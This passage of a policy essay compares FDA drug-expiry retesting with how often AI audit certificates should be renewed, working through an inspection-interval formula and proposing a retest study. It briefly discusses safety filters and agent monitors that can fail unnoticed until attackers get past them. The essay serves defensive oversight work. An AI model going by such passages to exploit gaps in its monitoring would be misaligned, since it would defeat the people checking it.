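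Drug testers have a clear limit to test against, such as 90% potency, while an AI audit may conclude only that the auditors found no evidence of a dangerous ability. Without a numerical limit, nobody can measure how close the system is to failing. The AI Now Institute, a research group that has examined the FDA as a model for AI regulation, points out that drug regulators can ask whether a drug meets an agreed end point, but the makers of general-purpose AI are much less likely to make a specific claim that anyone could test.

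Auditors can narrow this gap. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends that an audit conclusion state what is supposed to be robust, under which conditions and by which criteria. A certificate might state that a filter blocks at least 99% of a defined set of attacks. This would give the certificate a specification, although the set of attacks would become outdated.

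Finally, a date that is too early usually costs more for a drug than for an AI system. A hospital throws out the expired drug and buys another. When an AI certificate expires, the owner keeps the system and can get a new certificate by passing another test. The certificate's expiry date is therefore more like the retest date on a raw drug ingredient than the expiry date on a finished drug.

This difference has limits. Manufacturers can extend the expiry dates of some drugs, and a lapsed certificate could keep a sound AI product off the market for months if there are too few assessors.

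### Longer terms, regular retests or no lesson

Longer terms make most sense where a system and its surroundings barely change. If a factory runs a fixed model on its own computers to sort screws by size, an auditor who repeats the full assessment every year will probably find nothing new. A practitioner who gave feedback for *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* cautioned against reassessing a system after every minor change, and Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid overreacting.

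Frequent reassessment can discourage improvement. Experts told Brecker and colleagues that assessors often have to recheck the whole system after each round of learning, and that this is a main reason companies avoid systems that learn continuously.

Some audit findings also last longer than the models they describe. Over three rounds of testing, Facchini found a preference for elite graduates in every model from all five participating providers, and suggests auditing whole classes of models instead of single ones. A regulator could reasonably treat the existence of that bias as a lasting finding but its exact size as temporary.

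But none of these reasons depends on how long pills last. The screw sorter should have a long certificate term because of what it does and how little it changes, and a chatbot that searches the web doesn't share those features.

The FDA programme supports regular retests. The agency couldn't use age to predict which lots of atropine would last, so it had to test them. AI systems of the same age probably differ even more, because their developers update them at different times and their customers use them in different ways. A certificate should therefore lapse unless the system passes a retest.

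The FDA had trusted tests and a visible trend, but an AI assessor may have neither. Renewal would be worth little if the assessor reused a test that was no longer reliable. Someone also has to be able to call for a test before the expiry date when the system changes. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* suggests, for example, re-evaluating a system when the collection of documents it searches has changed by more than a set amount.

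A sceptic could object that drugs and AI certificates have little in common except the word "expiry", and that a regulator who wants to know how long AI assessments last should study AI assessments. The sceptic is right about the numbers. The durability of ciprofloxacin depends on its chemistry, so neither the 88% figure nor the average extension of 66 months is evidence about AI.

The drug programme does raise the question of how often to check something that can fail without anyone noticing. That question isn't specific to chemistry, and engineers have a method for answering it for standby generators, stored missiles and railway equipment.

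### How often to test

*Inspection Policies*, a chapter on equipment maintenance, balances the cost of testing against the harm from failures that nobody has noticed. The simplest version uses four quantities:

- c is the cost of one test
- r is the yearly failure rate
- h is the harm a failed system causes in a year while nobody notices
- T is the number of years between tests

Testing every T years costs c/T a year. If a failure is equally likely at any point between two tests, it goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, or T/2 years, and does hT/2 of harm. With r failures a year, the expected harm is rhT/2 a year. The total is:

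average yearly cost ≈ c/T + rhT/2

A longer interval lowers the cost of testing and raises the expected harm. To find the cheapest interval, take the derivative with respect to T, which is −c/T² + rh/2, and set it to zero:

T = √(2c/(rh))

At this interval, the owner expects to lose as much to unnoticed failures as it spends on tests. The table below gives all amounts in units of the cost of one test, so a harm of 10 means a year of unnoticed failure does as much damage as ten tests cost. The last column is the share of systems that would pass each test if they failed at a constant rate.

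| Yearly failure rate (r) | Yearly harm (h) | Best interval (T) | Share passing each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 2 years | About 90% |
| 50% | 10 | About 7.6 months | About 73% |
| 5% | 1,000 | About 2.4 months | About 99% |

The formula is an approximation. For the second row, exact equations in the same chapter give 7.2 months for minimising the cost up to the discovery of the first failure, and 8.5 months for minimising the average cost per year. The differences are smaller in the other two rows.

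Testing twice or half as often as the best schedule raises the total cost by only 25%, so an estimate of the failure rate can be wrong by a factor of four without adding much to it. But if a regulator used the two-year interval from the first row for the system in the third, the total cost would be about five times the minimum.

The rule can also show what a given term implies. Four years, the EU's maximum for biometric systems, is the best interval if r × h equals one-eighth of the cost of a test. Suppose a test costs $450,000, the middle of the range that Brundage and colleagues give for a basic audit of an advanced AI system, and the failure rate is 5% a year. Four years would then be the best interval if an unnoticed failure did about $1.1 million of harm a year. A failure in a face-recognition system used across a country could easily do more harm than that, while a failure in one used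 on a few hundred people might not.

If one test covers many identical copies, the possible harm grows with the number of copies but the cost of the test doesn't. Going from one copy to 100 moves a system from the first row of the table to the third and cuts the best interval between tests from two years to 2.4 months. This doesn't happen with separate drug lots, because each needs its own test. Brundage and colleagues expect that automation could make audits cheaper, and if a test cost a quarter as much, the best interval would be half as long.

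### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that the test finds every failure, that the failure rate is constant, and that the owner fixes a failed system at once. It also assumes that harm builds up steadily and can be expressed in the same units as the cost of testing. Several of these assumptions are false for AI systems.

A test that can miss failures should be repeated at shorter intervals. If each test has an independent 50% chance of catching a failure, failures go unnoticed for an average of one and a half intervals instead of half an interval. The two-year interval in the table then falls to about 14 months. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for tests that can miss failures and take time to carry out. But if a test misses a fault because it doesn't cover that kind of fault, the assessor needs a different test, since repeating the same one more often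 won't help.

*Inspection Policies* shows that the interval between tests should be inversely proportional to the square root of the current failure rate. For AI medical devices, the yearly rate of first recalls fell from 3.4% in the first year after clearance to about 0.9% in the fourth and fifth. On those figures, regulators could wait nearly twice as long between tests in the fourth year as in the first.

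The failure rate in the formula should cover only failures that would stay hidden until the next test. If continuous monitoring caught nine out of ten failures immediately, the best interval between tests would be about three times as long. That is a reason to combine monitoring with a fixed date, provided the monitoring is reliable.

### Why a high pass rate doesn't mean wasted tests

A retest can be necessary even if the system passes, because nobody knew the result in advance. So an 88% pass rate doesn't mean that 88% of the tests were unnecessary. In the table, a regulator who tests at exactly the right times still sees about 90% of systems pass in the first case and 99% in the third. The most dangerous system has the highest pass rate because the high stakes justify testing it before it has had much time to fail.

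Suppose assessors test 100 systems at a total cost of 100 units and find five failures. If each failed system would have done 1,000 units of harm over the next year, the tests prevented 5,000 units of harm. If each would have done only 10, the tests prevented 50 in that year and would recover that cost only if the failures would otherwise have stayed hidden for at least two years. The pass rate is 95% in both cases, so you can't tell from the pass rate alone whether the tests were worthwhile.

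The drug programme saved money when medicine passed testing, because the military could keep stock it would otherwise have replaced. A long run of passes wasn't a good reason to stop testing, since one product first failed on its 13th lot and another on its 27th.

The pass rate is still evidence of the failure rate. If 12% of AI systems failed a retest after one year, the failure rate would be about 13% a year. With a yearly harm of 10, the best interval between tests would be about 15 months. An 88% pass rate for AI certificates could therefore be an argument for nearly annual tests. If the pass rate were 99.9% with the same harm, the best interval would be about 14 years.

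### AI uses with little margin

Each reason for a drug's narrow margin has a counterpart in the formula. Quick decay raises r, while sensitivity to small errors and toxicity both raise h. If people notice failures quickly, fewer failures last until the next test.

A safeguard that people rarely need is like nitroglycerin in that its failure can go unnoticed until someone needs it. A company may not learn that its filter against requests for help with biological weapons has stopped working until someone gets past it. The same is true of a monitor meant to stop an AI agent from attacking other computers. The failure rate may also be high, because attackers keep looking for weaknesses.

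Such failures are hard to put a price on, and much of the harm might come at once instead of building up month by month. For standby generators, *Inspection Policies* describes another approach, which is to choose the longest interval between tests that keeps the chance of a dead generator during a power cut below a fixed limit. For a constant failure rate r and a test interval T, that chance is about rT/2. A regulator that wanted no more than a 1% chance of a safeguard being broken when needed could test about every five months if the failure rate were 5% a year, but would have to test about every two weeks if it were 50%.

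Systems that make many sensitive decisions every day are more like insulin. A program that recommends drug doses could harm patients through a small, consistent error, even if it rarely fails completely. Hospitals may catch the error before the next audit by comparing the program's recommendations with patients' results, much as people with diabetes measure their blood sugar.

Hiring and lending tools also make many consequential decisions, but the people they affect have no such measurement. A rejected applicant usually can't see how the tool treated someone else with the same qualifications. The AI Now Institute notes that the users of AI, such as employers and banks, often aren't the people it affects most. These companies may therefore have little reason to look for faults, which makes outside tests more important.

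| AI use | Closest drug | Why the margin is narrow or wide | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter against help with weapons | Nitroglycerin | Failure may stay hidden until an attack succeeds | Frequent tests with new methods of attack |
| Program that recommends doses | Insulin | Small errors can harm many patients | Continuous comparison with patients' results, plus audits |
| Hiring or lending tool | Insulin, but without blood sugar readings | Small biases affect many people who can't detect them | Repeated tests with matched applicants |
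| Grocery replacement suggestions | A stable tablet with a wide dose range | Mistakes are cheap and customers notice them | Ordinary monitoring by the company |

Instacart's grocery system is in the safest row even though its accuracy fell sharply within a month. A system that fails often doesn't need frequent outside audits if each failure does little harm and customers complain quickly.

### An AI counterpart to the FDA's retests

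To find out how long AI assessments last, researchers could copy the FDA's method. They would freeze a group of certified systems, repeat the full audits at set intervals, and report the share that pass. Freezing means keeping an exact copy of the model and everything it runs with, including its instructions, settings, software and tools. Retesting whatever model has the same name wouldn't be enough, as GPT-4.1's changed behaviour suggests. The developer would have to store the copy and let auditors verify that nobody had altered it.

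A frozen copy can't show what updates do, so the researchers should also test the product that customers currently receive. Facchini recommends that every response from a provider's model identify the version that produced it, which would help auditors match each result to a particular update. They should test both versions with the original audit and with the best current methods:

| | Original audit | Audit with current methods |
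|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | Shows how consistent the audit is, since nothing has changed | Adds the effect of stronger attacks and better ways to draw out abilities |
| Current product | Shows the effect of updates | Shows the combined effect |

Facchini's comparison of GPT-4.1 over a year belongs in the bottom left of this table, because Facchini repeated the same audit on the model that OpenAI was then serving. Without the other three combinations, researchers can't easily separate a change in the system from a change in what testers know how to find.

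The design could also avoid some weaknesses of the drug data. The FDA left out drugs it knew to be unstable, so AI researchers should choose certified systems at random. They should fix the pass mark before the first retest. They should also report withdrawn systems separately instead of dropping them from the results, because companies may be quickest to withdraw the systems that are about to fail.

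Thirty products would be enough for a rough start. If all 30 passed after a year, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. But if the products used only five underlying models, and a fault in a model affected every product built on it, the sample would be closer to five. The failure rate of the models could then be as high as 45%. The researchers should include as many different models as they can and report the results by model as well as by product.

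Based on Brundage and colleagues' cost estimate for a basic audit, testing 30 systems once would cost between $9 million and $18 million, and testing both the frozen and current versions would cost more. An automated test of a single property would be far cheaper, but it would show only how long that one finding lasts.

Regulators could start using the results before the study ended. *Procedure to Establish Inspection Intervals of Regularly Maintained In-Service Units* (Mengert, Davin and Weinstock, 1996) describes a method for railway equipment that uses the share of units found broken in one round of inspections to set the time until the next. In its example, the manager of a building with 12,000 light bulbs wants to be 95% confident that no more than 5% are out at any time, and shortens the inspection interval from 12 months to seven. The method assumes that the bulbs fail independently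 and at a constant rate, so a regulator would have to adapt it for AI products that share a model.
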